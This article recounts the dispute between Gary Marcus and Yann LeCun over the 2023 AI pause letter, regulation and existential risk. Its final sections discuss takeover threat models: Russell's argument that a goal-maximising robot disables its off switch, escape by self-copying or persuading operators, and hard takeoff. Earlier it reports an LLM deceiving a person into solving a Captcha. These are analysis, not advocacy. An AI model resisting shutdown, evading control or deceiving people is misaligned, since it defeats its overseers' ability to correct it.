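# Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun on the 2023 AI pause letter and existential risk

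## Marcus, LeCun and the letter that divided them

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, signed it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning and then chief AI scientist at Meta, refused. The laboratories did not pause, and the two men kept arguing about how dangerous AI is and what governments should do about it. Their dispute is odd because they mostly agreed about the technology itself. Both thought that the models causing the alarm were a poor route to human-level intelligence.

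Those models are large language models (LLMs), AI systems like the one behind ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next words. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, though some people set the bar higher. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass death, that may fall short of extinction. Someone can believe that AI might help kill millions of people and still find extinction far-fetched.

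### Two careers

LeCun made his name with neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections, example by example, until the outputs come out right. "Deep learning" uses such networks with many layers. LeCun took up the idea in the 1980s and many people mocked it for decades, according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*. In 2018 he shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He was a professor at New York University (NYU) while also working at Meta. His belief that intelligence is mostly learned goes back to his student days in Paris, when he read a book about a debate between the linguist Noam Chomsky and the psychologist Jean Piaget. Chomsky held that people have an inbuilt capacity for language, while Piaget held that they learn most of it. The Financial Times, in a January 2026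 interview excerpted in *Chomsky and the origins of AI research*, described this as LeCun's lightbulb moment.

Marcus programmed computers as a child but did his graduate work on the human mind, partly because AI did not seem to be making progress, as he told Synced in *AI Hasn't Found Its Isaac Newton* (2019). He became a professor of psychology and neural science at NYU, studied how children learn language, and founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought.

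One of Marcus's early experiments explains much of what he has said since. In 1997, as he recounted in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he trained small neural networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns whatever number it is given. He wrote the numbers in binary, so that 7 meant switching on the units for 4, 2 and 1. He trained the networks only on even numbers, then tested them on both even and odd ones. They handled even numbers they had never seen but failed on every odd number, giving, for instance, f(15) = 14. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the networks had never been trained to switch that output on.

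Marcus concluded that networks interpolate among their training examples and cannot extrapolate beyond them. The rules "copy the number" and "copy the number, but end in 0" fit the training data equally well, so the network arguably made no mistake. But a person would pick the first rule at once, and Marcus thought this was because people have a built-in ability to handle variables like x. He wanted machines to have a similar ability built in.

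### From a friendly debate to Galactica

On 5 October 2017 the two men debated this at NYU. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' announcement, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, billed it as a "nature-nurture" debate about AI, with LeCun arguing for general learning mechanisms and Marcus for built-in structure. Marcus opened with a list of points of agreement that LeCun had approved earlier that day, and the dinner afterwards "was a good time for all", as Marcus recalled in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*.

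The peace lasted three months, until Marcus posted *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* on 2 January 2018. The paper set out ten concerns, including that deep learning needs enormous numbers of examples, copes badly with small changes in a task, has no natural way to represent the nested structure of a sentence, and does not distinguish causes from correlations. As evidence, Marcus cited an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a single distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test, and average accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning but combine it with symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols, much as algebra works for any value of x. He wrote that apocalyptic fears about AI still seemed, for now, to be the "stuff of science fiction".

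LeCun called Marcus's paper "mostly wrong". He said Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations, and suggested that he had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which needs examples labelled by people. Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) collected these replies, along with ten tweets from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who pointed out that neural translation worked better than anything symbolic AI had produced. LeCun's point about labels had some force, and LLMs have since strengthened it, because in ordinary text the next word serves as the label. But Marcus's paper had already discussed LeCun's own work on learning from unlabelled video, and objected that such systems would still need a lot of data and still lack explicit variables.

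By November 2018 it was getting hard to say what Marcus and LeCun disagreed about. The Next Web's *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter* (2018) reported an exchange in which LeCun tweeted that it was obvious to everyone that something was missing, that the interesting question was what, and that deep learning would be "part of the solution". Marcus had said as much in January. Their remaining quarrel was partly about manners. Marcus told Synced that LeCun was a "frenemy" who attacked his credentials instead of his arguments. In the same interview, he said his biggest concern about AI was that people would rely on unreliable systems for anything from sorting job applications to controlling weapons.

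The quarrel then turned to credit for ideas. In 2022 LeCun began telling interviewers that current methods lacked essential pieces, and Marcus (2022), in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, compared seven of LeCun's remarks with earlier ones of his own. Some are close matches, such as Marcus's 2012 line that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon, an image LeCun used ten years later. Others prove little, because the shared idea was an old one. Both men wanted machines with common sense, for example, but AI researchers had wanted that for decades. LeCun told the technology site ZDNET that Marcus was "not an AI person" and had never written a peer-reviewed paper on AI. The claim about papers was false, and ZDNET corrected it.

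The worst fight was over Galactica, an LLM that Meta built to help scientists. Meta released a public demo on 15 November 2022, and LeCun tweeted that it "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". Users soon found that it invented papers, sometimes crediting them to real researchers, and would write an encyclopedia article on the history of bears in space. Meta took the demo down three days later. LeCun wrote, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He also approvingly shared a tweet that blamed Marcus and people like him for the removal.

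The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work*, objected that Meta had made the decision, not Marcus, and LeCun defended himself in the comments. He said Galactica was a research project, best understood as a "super predictive keyboard", and that the team that built it had taken it down because they were so distressed by the reaction. He also said critics had greatly overestimated the risk. They had asked it about the benefits of eating crushed glass and then announced that it would destroy society, which LeCun compared to wanting to ban kitchen knives because people can stab with them. Gelman answered that prompts like that are a fair test if you invite the public to look for weaknesses. He seems right, and LeCun had promised much more than a keyboard in his launch-day tweet. Still, Marcus and LeCun had a real disagreement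 beneath the insults. Marcus thought that fluent, unreliable text generators could do serious harm once anyone could use them, while LeCun thought that this exaggerated the harm and ignored the benefits.

### The "off-ramp"

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November, and it succeeded where Galactica had failed. In January LeCun told reporters that it was "nothing revolutionary", though "well put together" (Carpenter 2023, *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative’*). On 4 February 2023 he tweeted, "On the highway towards Human-Level AI, Large Language Model is an off-ramp."

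Marcus was delighted. He wrote that LeCun had begun to "channel Marcus", and he offered to make peace with LeCun. In late March, when Marcus explained in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* why he was worried about AI, he made clear that his opinion of LLMs had not changed: "I still think, with Yann LeCun," he wrote, that they are an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI.

They had different reasons for thinking so. LeCun's main complaint was that text leaves out much of what people and animals know about the physical world. He and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued in *AI and the limits of language* that a system trained on language alone would never come near human intelligence, however long it was trained. LeCun also told an audience that spring that LLMs were far from being able to "reason and plan", according to Northeastern University's *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?*.

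LeCun's alternative was a "world model", the central idea of a position paper he posted in June 2022. Benzon reproduced the paper's abstract in *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Roughly, the system takes the present state and a possible action, and predicts the next state. It can then try out sequences of actions internally and choose the one whose predicted outcome best serves its goal. It would learn to predict by watching the world, without human labels, and it would predict in abstract terms, so it could predict that a tree will stay put without predicting the details of every leaf.

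Marcus thought that LLMs lacked what he called cognitive models, which are explicit internal records of people, objects and events that a program can update and reason about. In 2020 he had written that expecting these to emerge from ever larger amounts of text was "like waiting for a miracle". He wanted engineers to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and to build in basic notions of space, time and objects from the start, as he believed evolution had done for infants.

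A world model and a cognitive model are similar. They differ in where their structure comes from, and even that is a matter of degree. In the October 2022 ZDNET interview *AI critic Gary Marcus*, Marcus said he and LeCun mainly agreed that "scaling alone is not enough", meaning that bigger networks would not by themselves produce the intelligence that matters. He added that LeCun would like everything to be learned. But as Marcus had pointed out in 2018, LeCun's most famous invention, the convolutional network, has a fact about the world built in before any learning starts, namely that an object stays the same object when it moves across an image.

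### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute dated its letter 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute tried to keep the letter under embargo, but it leaked on social media and pranksters added false signatures. By the morning of 29 March it was public, with more than 1,100 names, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and LeCun's fellow Turing laureate Bengio (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). It now has 31,810. The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. Everyone else, including Marcus, first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

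The central request of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was that all AI labs "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange it quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". Andrew Ng, another prominent deep-learning researcher, thought a pause could work only if governments imposed it, and he called the proposal a "terrible idea".

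During the six months, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, with independent auditors checking compliance. The protocols had to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a demanding standard from criminal law that the institute did not define in engineering terms. Research to make existing models more accurate and reliable could continue, as could sales of products already on the market. The institute also wanted governments to move much faster on AI law. Its proposals included new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks to identify AI-generated material, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

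The letter did not define "more powerful" or explain how anyone would verify a pause. Two days after its release, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) suggested measuring power by the total computation used in a training run, but gave no threshold. The institute also conceded that the reforms it wanted would take longer than six months, but it hoped a pause would help create the political will for them.

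The letter's case for a pause consisted of four questions. The two near-term questions were whether to let machines flood our information channels with "propaganda and untruth" and whether to automate away all the jobs. The two longer-term questions were whether to develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization". The word "extinction" does not appear in the text, although a footnote cites books and papers on existential risk.

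GPT-4 was already capable enough to produce propaganda, whereas losing control of civilisation would presumably require machines far more capable than any that existed in 2023. The letter's main remedy, a halt to training the next generation of models, fits the long-term worry much better, because it would have done little about propaganda from the models people were already using. Some critics thought the long-term worry distracted from more immediate harms. Emily Bender, a linguist whose paper on the dangers of language models the institute had cited in support, said that the harms had never been about "too powerful A.I." Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expected the real damage to come from existing LLMs making mistakes once companies connected them to the internet. Marcus had a similar fear, but Narayanan thought the letter would make the problem harder to deal with.

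The Future of Life Institute did not require signatories to believe that AGI was near. Its FAQ included the question "What if I still think AGI is hype?", and the answer began "That's OK". The institute went on to say that malicious people could still misuse existing systems, and that ordinary users could still be misled by them, or worse. Someone who regarded LLMs as an off-ramp could therefore sign without contradicting himself.

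## Why Marcus signed and LeCun refused, March and April 2023

Marcus's signature puzzled people who had read his complaints about language models for years. In a Twitter thread, people guessed at what he now believed, and a colleague asked him whether the letter wouldn't "create unjustified fears of imminent AGI". On 28 March 2023, as the letter was leaking, Marcus replied that he had not changed his mind about LLMs but thought they could be dangerous anyway.

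### Mediocre AI risk

Marcus argued that the damage something can do depends less on its intelligence than on its power, which often comes down to access. He pointed out that "a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world".

Marcus thought LLMs were still unreliable but were gaining much more access. They had posed little problem as a laboratory curiosity, but now criminals knew about them and companies were connecting them to other software. He cited Adept, a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate more or less any software tool. OpenAI had also reported that an LLM tricked a person into solving a Captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. Marcus thought a model that could do that could create "all kinds of mayhem" in the wrong hands.

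Marcus called the danger "MAI risk", for "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable AI that huge numbers of people use and that has access to the world. Hinton and Musk seemed to him to be worried instead about computers that rapidly improve themselves, which he did not see as an immediate possibility.

Marcus thought even mediocre AI could cause a catastrophe. He started from a report that Europol, the European Union's police agency, had published the day before. Europol expected criminals to use LLMs to write phishing messages faster and more convincingly, and to imitate the way particular people write. It also thought the models could help terrorists gather information, for instance about financing or anonymous file sharing. Marcus went much further. He thought that terrorists helped by LLMs, and perhaps by a flood of AI-generated propaganda, might set off a nuclear war or release a germ deadlier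 than covid-19. He wrote that many people could die, though maybe not everyone, which made the risk catastrophic, but he did not insist that it was existential.

The first steps of this route are easy to believe, but Marcus left out most of the later ones. He did not explain how propaganda would lead a nuclear power to launch its missiles, or how a chatbot would help someone make and release a pathogen. His emphasis on unreliability also fits the pathogen scenario poorly. An LLM that makes things up is still useful to a propagandist, who doesn't much care whether a text is true, but one wrong instruction can ruin an attempt to grow a virus. The pathogen scenario therefore gets more worrying as models become more reliable, so fraud and propaganda are much better examples of the danger from mediocre AI.

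Marcus's case also includes accidents, which can happen without any criminal intent. On 5 April, in Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023), he compared ChatGPT to a bull in a china shop, powerful and reckless, and complained that Silicon Valley wanted to hook such systems up to everything, including cars. This part of his case follows most directly from his view of the technology, because the less you trust LLMs, the more it should bother you to see companies put them in charge of things.

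Marcus did not claim to know how likely the worst outcomes were. He had mentioned 1% in a tweet that drew hundreds of responses, including one from Musk, but he now said it "was just a thought experiment". He added, "But it's not 0%." A nonzero probability is a weak reason for any particular action, since very few disasters have a probability of exactly zero.

One of Marcus's better reasons was that LLMs were a "dress rehearsal" for more capable machines, which might be even harder to control. He gave another when Dan Brickley, a Google researcher, asked him to rank AI among the world's other dangers. Marcus thought the ranking was a red herring. Car accidents kill fewer people than cancer, he wrote, but nobody concludes that we should drop seatbelt laws. This is a good answer to people who say that AI is the wrong thing to worry about. But it leaves open how much to give up for safety, and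 a pause would have had drawbacks.

Marcus told Marketplace that his most immediate concern was the 2024 American election, which he expected to be a "train wreck". He said people would be able to make fake news stories, complete with photographs, that looked like the work of real publications, and put out many variations of each. GPT-4 could already help people do this. He was afraid that voters would end up believing nothing.

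### A signature with reservations

In a second post on 28 March, Marcus announced that he had signed the letter and said he had not helped draft it. He immediately asked what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", and how anyone would know, given that OpenAI had published no details of the model's architecture or training data. He supported the spirit of the letter, which he took to be that people should proceed with caution until they understood the risks and benefits better. According to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, he told Reuters that "the letter isn't perfect, but the spirit is right."

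He then spent most of 29 March arguing with critics on Twitter, according to ForkLog's *Experts criticise plan to pause AI research*. Some called the whole thing a silly distraction. Another suggested that the signatories did not care about algorithmic bias, and Marcus answered that he had repeatedly argued for taking it seriously. He had written the day before, "We desperately need to stop dichotomizing," meaning that people could worry about present and future harms at once.

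Marcus gave his longest defence of the letter in a third post, *The Open Letter Controversy*, where he complained that many critics were attacking its sponsor instead of judging its content. The institute, he wrote, had not asked for a ban on AI, GPT-4 or most research, only for a brief pause on "one very specific project". Critics were welcome to propose something else, he said, but most had not, and doing nothing was "truly the most foolish option". He accepted one criticism, that the letter was full of hype, but didn't think the hype weakened the case for reining in systems that companies were releasing at such a scale.

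Marcus was right that the request was narrower than many critics claimed. But it did not address his own main worry, the models people already had, and he seems to have known it. By early May he had admitted to an interviewer that he did not really think the pause would make a difference. He had signed mostly to align himself with other critics of AI, and he would have preferred a pause in deploying new models. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, had similar doubts when he signed. He tweeted within hours that he didn't think a pause would "do much", and that he wanted more transparency, coordination and governance.

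Other people accepted Marcus's premise but disliked the letter. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut whose work the institute had cited, said that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make serious risks worse, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development is*. She criticised the letter because she thought other important risks were getting too little attention. Marcus and these critics differed in their political judgement. He was willing to put up with some hype if a letter with famous names on it pushed governments to act, and critics like Narayanan were not.

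### LeCun's refusal

LeCun's name was briefly on the letter too. Vice listed him among the false signatories, along with OpenAI head Sam Altman and Chinese president Xi Jinping. The institute deleted LeCun's name, but one commenter in the online discussion *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments* worried that most of the reputational damage was done because he had already heard about it.

LeCun did not sign, and he soon mocked such proposals on Twitter. He compared them to the Catholic Church's attempts to suppress printing, and later to the Ottoman Empire's ban on the printing press, according to the essay *Artifical Intelligence, the Printing Press, and the Ottomans*. *Most leading AI experts believe that advanced AI could be* reports that by early May he was calling people who warned of severe and imminent danger "professional scaremongers".

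LeCun gave a fuller and more polite account on Friday 7 April, in a YouTube conversation with Andrew Ng called "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea". VentureBeat reported that thousands of people watched it. According to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, his first reaction was that the letter "smacks me of a new wave of obscurantism", meaning hostility to the spread of knowledge. He thought few of the signatories really believed that AGI might be switched on one day and promptly eliminate humanity. He found others "much more reasonable" and agreed with them that there were real problems in making AI controllable, factual and non-toxic.

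Marcus clearly belonged with the reasonable ones. LeCun replied to them that future systems would not follow the same blueprint as GPT-4, and that new ideas, which would come only from continued research, would make those systems much easier to control. He added that AI was already helping with some of the harms in question. Language models of a different type from ChatGPT, he said, had made social networks much better at detecting hate speech in most of the world's languages, which had been impossible five years earlier.

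This reply would work better against a general halt to research than against what the institute had requested. The institute had asked laboratories to stop training bigger versions of the kind of model that LeCun considered an off-ramp, and had explicitly encouraged work on accuracy and reliability. On LeCun's own view, six months without a larger GPT should have done science very little harm, and might even have pushed researchers towards the new ideas he wanted. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the letter refused to sign because he thought that a limit on scaling would lead laboratories to do more new research, and that dangerous AGI would come from that research.

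LeCun also thought it was too early to work on the safety of human-level machines. He had no doubt that they would arrive within a few decades, but nobody yet had a blueprint for one, and he asked how you could design seatbelts for a car that doesn't exist. Ng argued that if AGI was fifty years off, it was hard to see what a six-month delay at the start would achieve. Both arguments work fairly well against someone who wanted to use the six months to make AGI safe, but they don't apply to Marcus's complaint, which was about AI systems already in use.

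### The printing press

In the same conversation, LeCun compared AI to the printing press, his favourite analogy. He said the Catholic Church had resisted the press because it thought printing would destroy society, and added, "And it did." People read the Bible for themselves, the Protestant movement followed, and Europe had religious wars for a couple of hundred years. But printing also spread science, rationalism and democracy, and LeCun judged its overall effect to be good. The Ottoman Empire, he said, stopped the press and became an intellectual backwater. He argued that AI would amplify human intelligence as books had, and might bring about a new renaissance, and he asked why anyone would want to stop it.

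LeCun retold the story of the Ottoman printing ban in March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He added that the ban covered only printing in Arabic, and that a minister in the United Arab Emirates had told him one of its purposes was to protect a powerful guild of calligraphers.

The Ottoman half of the story is doubtful as history. As the essay on AI and the Ottomans points out, some two centuries passed between the ban and the empire's obvious decline, and a great deal else happened in Europe during that time. There was even something like a test. The sultan eventually allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika to open a press, and by his death in 1747 he had printed about 17 books, in runs of around 500 copies. Of roughly 10,000 copies in all, some 3,000 were still unsold. His press closed not long afterwards. If few people wanted printed books, lifting the ban earlier might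 not have changed very much. (The essay nevertheless agrees with LeCun that banning AI would not work.)

But if the history is right, the printing analogy is a good argument against people who want to keep knowledge from the public because they fear what the public will do with it. It even has some force against Marcus, who worried partly that bad people would be able to write more, and more persuasively. Printing helped bad people in the same way, and banning it would still have been a mistake.

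LeCun's printing press analogy has much less force against Marcus's complaint about reliability. A printing press reproduces what an author has written, whereas a press comparable to the LLMs of 2023 would alter sentences at random and add footnotes citing books that did not exist. Someone could support printing and still refuse to run a hospital on that press's output. The analogy also gets the scale wrong, because the Ottoman ban lasted 200 years by LeCun's account, while the institute wanted a pause of at least six months that would have left ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the market.

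LeCun deserves some credit for bringing up the religious wars himself, but they help Marcus's case more than his own. If a technology can benefit humanity in the long run and still contribute to two centuries of religious conflict, its long-run benefits are no reason to skip precautions. LeCun more or less said so, in terms Marcus would probably have accepted, when he told Ng that with a technology like this, people should maximise the good effects and minimise the bad ones, which "doesn't necessarily go through stopping it".

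### Research and products

Marcus and LeCun addressed the same audience that spring but mostly did not answer each other's arguments. Marcus mentioned LeCun only once in his three posts, to agree with him about the off-ramp. When an audience member asked LeCun how to interpret the disagreement among experts, the question was about Bengio, whom LeCun had known since the 1980s. Without mentioning Marcus, LeCun attributed Bengio's signature partly to politics, saying that Bengio was more suspicious of companies that control a technology for profit.

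Marcus and LeCun were closer on regulation than either let on. LeCun said he was "all for regulating products that get in the hands of people". He opposed regulating research and development because he thought it would only reduce the knowledge people needed to make the technology safer. Under product regulation, a company can train whatever it likes but must meet certain rules before or after putting the result on sale. Marcus preferred a pause in deployment, which is also a rule about products.

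Marcus and LeCun both cited medicine, aviation and cars as precedents. LeCun said that governments already intervene to protect the public from dangerous products in those fields, and Marcus wanted similar "proper measures" for AI.

LeCun's distinction between research and product development is also harder to apply to the letter than he made it sound. He told Ng that OpenAI had turned from a research laboratory into a company that built products, mostly for Microsoft, and revealed nothing about how they worked. GPT-4 was therefore "product development" rather than research. If so, a pause on training its successor would mainly have interrupted product development, and the charge of obscurantism is much weaker. LeCun half-conceded this when he said that stopping product development was "a question". He could still have answered that regulators should step in when a company offers a model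 to the public, and that training it harms nobody. That answer is reasonable if the danger begins with release, as it did in nearly all of Marcus's examples.

Their main disagreement was over how much harm should have to happen before anyone acted. Another audience member asked LeCun what would make a pause a good idea. He said that if a company deployed a product, perhaps in a small trial, and people identified real rather than imagined harm, the company should stop deploying it. He compared this to cars, which at first had bad brakes and no safety belts and became safer step by step. He thought it was very difficult to identify harms before they occurred. Marcus told Marketplace that he would like to guard against some harms before they happened. He admitted that most of the harms he feared had not happened yet, and that some, such as a rise in misinformation, were difficult to measure.

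LeCun's rule is sensible for a product that starts small and does visible damage when it fails. ChatGPT had not started small. Ng himself wrote the following week, in *Time to push back on AI pessimism*, that it was delivering value to hundreds of millions of users. And if misinformation is hard to measure, regulators who wait for proof of harm could wait a very long time. Drugs are also an awkward precedent for LeCun, because manufacturers have to show that a drug is safe before they can sell it. But Marcus's approach has no obvious limit, because people can imagine harms from any new technology and he offered no test for deciding which harms justified a delay.

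Supporters of the letter often cited the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, in California, where scientists agreed on containment measures for some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Marcus also mentioned later voluntary pauses on cloning and on some changes to human DNA that children would inherit. Ng thought Asilomar had been a good idea but was a bad comparison for AI. He said that even the most powerful government cannot switch off a pathogen once it has escaped, but governments can make companies shut down their servers.

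Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, was less sure. "I'm not sure there is a single plug," she had said the week before (Meyer, 2023, *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call for a*). Ng's point holds for a chatbot that runs only on its maker's machines. But in the same conversation, Ng praised Meta for releasing LLaMA, a language model that researchers could run on their own computers. Shutting down Meta's servers would not have switched off the copies running there.

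## The argument turns to extinction and open models, May to December 2023

On 16 May 2023 Marcus testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Senator Josh Hawley asked them about a six-month moratorium, and none of them would endorse one, although Marcus had signed the pause letter seven weeks earlier. Marcus told Hawley that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally", according to the official transcript (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). He wasn't sure that anyone needed to pause work on GPT-5, but he wanted companies to pause deployment until they could make a good case that their systems were safe.

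### A drug regulator for AI

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three specific reforms in plain English. Marcus first proposed a safety review before any widespread release, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines. If a company plans to introduce something to 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". He also wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and public funding for research into trustworthy AI.

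Four weeks later, Marcus (2023) added some detail in *Replies to Senate Queries*. A company planning a large release would submit a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that the product is safe enough. Outside experts could then demand more data or further safeguards. A small research deployment would need little more than registration.

Marcus and LeCun both supported product regulation, but LeCun would have waited for evidence of real harm instead of asking for proof of safety first. They could still have agreed on a rule, because LeCun had suggested small trials and Marcus told the senators that companies could find problems early by deploying a system to a million people, or even ten million.

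Altman also wanted licences, but for models above a certain level of computing power or capability, such as the ability to help create novel biological agents. Marcus cared mainly about the number of users. A threshold based on users makes sense for bad medical advice, which does more damage the more people receive it, but it would miss a system that helps one person make a pathogen. It also fits badly with one of Marcus's own examples, Auto-GPT, which let a language model use the internet and write code by itself, and which Marcus said frightened him. An outside developer had released it as open-source software, and such software has no users yet when a regulator would need to examine it.

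Marcus thought the United States needed a Cabinet-level organisation for AI, and he also wanted an international one. In April he and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, had called in The Economist for a "global, neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI", as quoted by The Decoder. Governments, large technology companies, universities and non-profits would support it. Marcus told the senators that even the companies should want this, because otherwise they might have to train a separate, expensive model for each of 190 countries. He admitted that how to bring it about was "over my pay grade".

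The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, liked the idea of a new agency but warned that without enough scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them". The libertarian Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* objected that a government with enough power to enforce such rules could monitor how people use AI and punish unapproved uses. That is a serious objection to policing users, but it has less force against reviewing a company's product before launch, which is most of what Marcus wanted. Governments did not create his agency, and in July 2026 *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) still argued that the world urgently needed one.

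### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the "risk of extinction" from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hinton and Bengio signed it, but Marcus and LeCun did not.

Marcus told the news agency AFP that he wasn't very concerned about extinction for now, because the scenarios were "not that concrete". According to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, he was more worried that people were building systems they could not control very well. He also asked why the signatories who were trying to build AGI were working on it at all if they really believed in the danger.

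Marcus did describe to AFP how AI might lead to nuclear war: someone uses it to manipulate the markets, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the two countries escalate. This was an improvement on March, when he had not explained how AI-generated falsehoods might lead anyone to launch missiles, but he still left out most of the steps between a market crash and a nuclear exchange. If he believed even this much, he agreed with a good part of the statement and could have signed a version that said "catastrophe" instead of "extinction".

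LeCun wrote on Twitter that it was premature to discuss how to make superhuman AI safe until somebody had a basic design for even a dog-level AI. In Paris two weeks later, he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Yet he also said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people.

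LeCun seems to have expected human-level machines sooner than Marcus did. Marcus had suggested fifty years to the Senate, as a loose guess. By one account of what LeCun said that June, he thought it might take between five and twenty. He disagreed with Marcus about extinction because he thought people would keep control of AI when it became strong, not because he thought it would stay weak.

### LeCun's case against a takeover

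LeCun defended this view on 22 June at a public debate in Toronto on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Bengio argued for the motion with Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute. LeCun argued against it with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Marcus did not take part.

LeCun still started from the point he had made to Ng, that nobody had a design for human-level AI. Asking how to make it safe, he now said, was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. He thought people were frightened because they pictured a superintelligence as a bigger LLM. He agreed with people who called LLMs unsafe, but said the technology was "also not the future" (Kahn, 2023, *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*). He predicted that developers would almost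 completely abandon LLMs within a few years.

The best reply came from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*. Byrnes agreed with LeCun that LLMs were a dead end, but pointed out that LeCun had outlined a design of his own, the world-model system in his 2022 paper. Such a system picks whichever actions best serve its goal, so its behavior depends on what that goal is. Byrnes thought LeCun's approach would produce machines that pursued their own interests with "callous disregard for humanity". He may be wrong about that, but LeCun could hardly say both that it was too early to discuss safety and that his own design would be safe.

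LeCun also denied that an intelligent machine would want to take over, calling the fear "a projection of human nature on machines". He argued that people and other social animals compete for dominance because evolution gave them that drive, and that engineers need not build it into machines. He is surely right that intelligence and ambition are different things.

Stuart Russell had already answered LeCun in a 2019 argument on Facebook. Russell argued that a machine doesn't need a drive for dominance to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve its goal if it is off. If a robot scores 1 for fetching the coffee and 0 for failing, and there is a 1% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, its expected score is 0.99. If it can first disable the switch without losing points, its expected score is 1. A robot that maximises its score will therefore disable the switch, even though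 nobody gave it a wish to survive.

LeCun answered Russell that only very foolish engineers would leave safeguards out of the goal. He is right about the coffee example, where any penalty above 0.01 for touching the switch will make the robot leave it alone. It is harder to do this for a machine that can find ways around the switch that its designers never thought of, such as copying itself to another computer or persuading the person in charge to go home. I.J. Good's old hope that a clever machine would tell us how to control it doesn't help much, since we would need to trust the machine first. Russell showed that a machine can seek power without wanting it, but neither he nor LeCun showed whether engineers will prevent this.

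Some people who fear an AI takeover imagine a hard takeoff, in which an AI improves itself so fast that nobody has time to respond. LeCun tweeted that spring that this was "utterly impossible". When Blumenthal asked about it, Marcus was much less sure. He said that existing systems could improve themselves only modestly, and that much greater self-improvement could come in two years or in twenty. Marcus's answer is better, because neither man had evidence to justify the word "utterly". A slower takeoff would give people time to react, but they would still have to notice the problem and agree to stop.

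LeCun compared AI safety to the gradual engineering that made jet travel reliable, and said that people were "not stupid enough" to give enormous power to systems they had not tested in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computer environments. He told his Paris audience that any AI would sit in a data centre and people could use its off switch. Taylor reported him as saying that if people found a design unsafe, they would not build it. He had gone further on Twitter, writing that at worst nobody would find a way to make such machines safe, and so nobody would deploy them.

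Byrnes replied that fire spreading through a city looks like a minor problem to an outsider because it rarely happens, but it rarely happens because the fire chief treats it as a very serious problem. LeCun was saying that there was no existential risk because engineers would deal with it, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit that there was a risk so that somebody would deal with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had argued with LeCun on Twitter that April, had long argued that engineers learn from crashes, but nobody would be left to learn from the first serious failure of a superhuman AI if it killed everyone.

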